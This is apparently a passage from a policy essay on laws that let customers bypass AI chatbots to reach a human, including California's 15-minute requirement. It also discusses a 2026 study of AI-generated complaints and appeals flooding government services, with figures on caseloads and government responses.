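California's final version addresses part of the objection by letting a company that can't connect someone within 15 minutes book a call for a quieter hour, so it doesn't have to shorten the calls already in progress. Supporters also had a good reason for wanting some limit, since an option to speak to a person is of little use if the wait is two hours. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that even when customers can bypass a chatbot, companies often leave them on hold for a long time.

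Public agencies have less room to adapt. A company with $500 million in revenue can hire agents and raise its prices, but an agency has to work within the budget lawmakers set. To answer faster, it may have to move staff away from processing claims, as the Social Security Administration did. A fixed limit also gives someone asking about opening hours the same priority as someone whose benefit has stopped. Agencies might do better with a short limit for stopped payments, seizures and upcoming appeal deadlines, and a longer one for everything else.

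### Reaching someone who can fix the problem

In June, CalChamber asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute requirement or only one who could resolve the issue. The enacted definition covers any employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service or support. A company can therefore comply by connecting a customer to someone who can only read from a script. If that person transfers the customer, the one-hour cap on escalation queues limits the wait, but the law doesn't require a transfer.

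According to National Law Review, Georgetown law professor Adam Levitin also questions whether representatives under New York's proposal will solve problems if they are limited to scripts or lack authority. He warns that compliance costs may raise prices. Social Security callers already sometimes reach staff who can't act on their case.

A stronger right would be harder to write, but lawmakers could require that the person who answers can see the customer's file and the automated conversation, and can either correct a mistake or pass it to a named colleague who can. Some cases would have to be passed on, because letting everyone who answers a phone cancel debts would invite fraud and mistakes. For those cases, the agency could set a deadline for the colleague's reply and record whether the colleague corrected the problem.

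Suppliers' pricing may also affect how readily a system hands customers to a person. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Buyers therefore don't pay for failed automation, but a supplier earns more when its AI doesn't hand the customer over.

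### AI-written complaints

A right to human review also takes more staff time as more people use it, and AI has made complaints and appeals easier to write. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* for public services where the public's use of AI had caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests.

The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government. Language models found and documented candidate services, and a human checked each case. A service was included only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to submit, there was evidence of a change in demand, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met all three conditions, including 19 in justice and legal services, ten in regulatory complaints and nine in benefits.

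In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some submissions were more than 4,000 pages long.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have measured how much of the growth AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release, and policy changes or economic conditions may explain others. Officials with a backlog may also find AI a convenient explanation. But the study probably missed many cases, because officials can recognise AI-written prose more easily than a short online form that an AI has filled in.

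More complaints can be a good thing, since most people who are unhappy with a public service never complain. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had raised German claimants' chances of success. But if those chances stayed the same, a 55% rise in cases would mean 55% more people winning.

The extra work still falls on a limited number of reviewers. An official who handles 20 objections in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. With 55% more objections and no extra staff, she has about 15 minutes, and less if the letters are also longer. She may then approve the original decision without reading the file properly, which satisfies a right to human review only in form.

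Governments had responded in 56% of the cases. In 14 cases they made requests harder to submit. For example, Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on their IP address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Such measures work quickly, but they deter poorer and less confident people as well as those who send thousands of pages. In 21 cases governments introduced AI tools, mostly for a single step such as sorting comments. This could save reviewers time, but if an AI summary leaves out a fact that an appeal depends on, the reviewer may never see it.

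Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments identify their most exposed services in advance, clarify which responses are legal, and add digital identity checks to those most at risk. With identity checks, an agency could limit each person's requests without charging everyone a fee. The agency would need another route for people who can't sign in, such as the Canadian taxpayers locked out of their online accounts.
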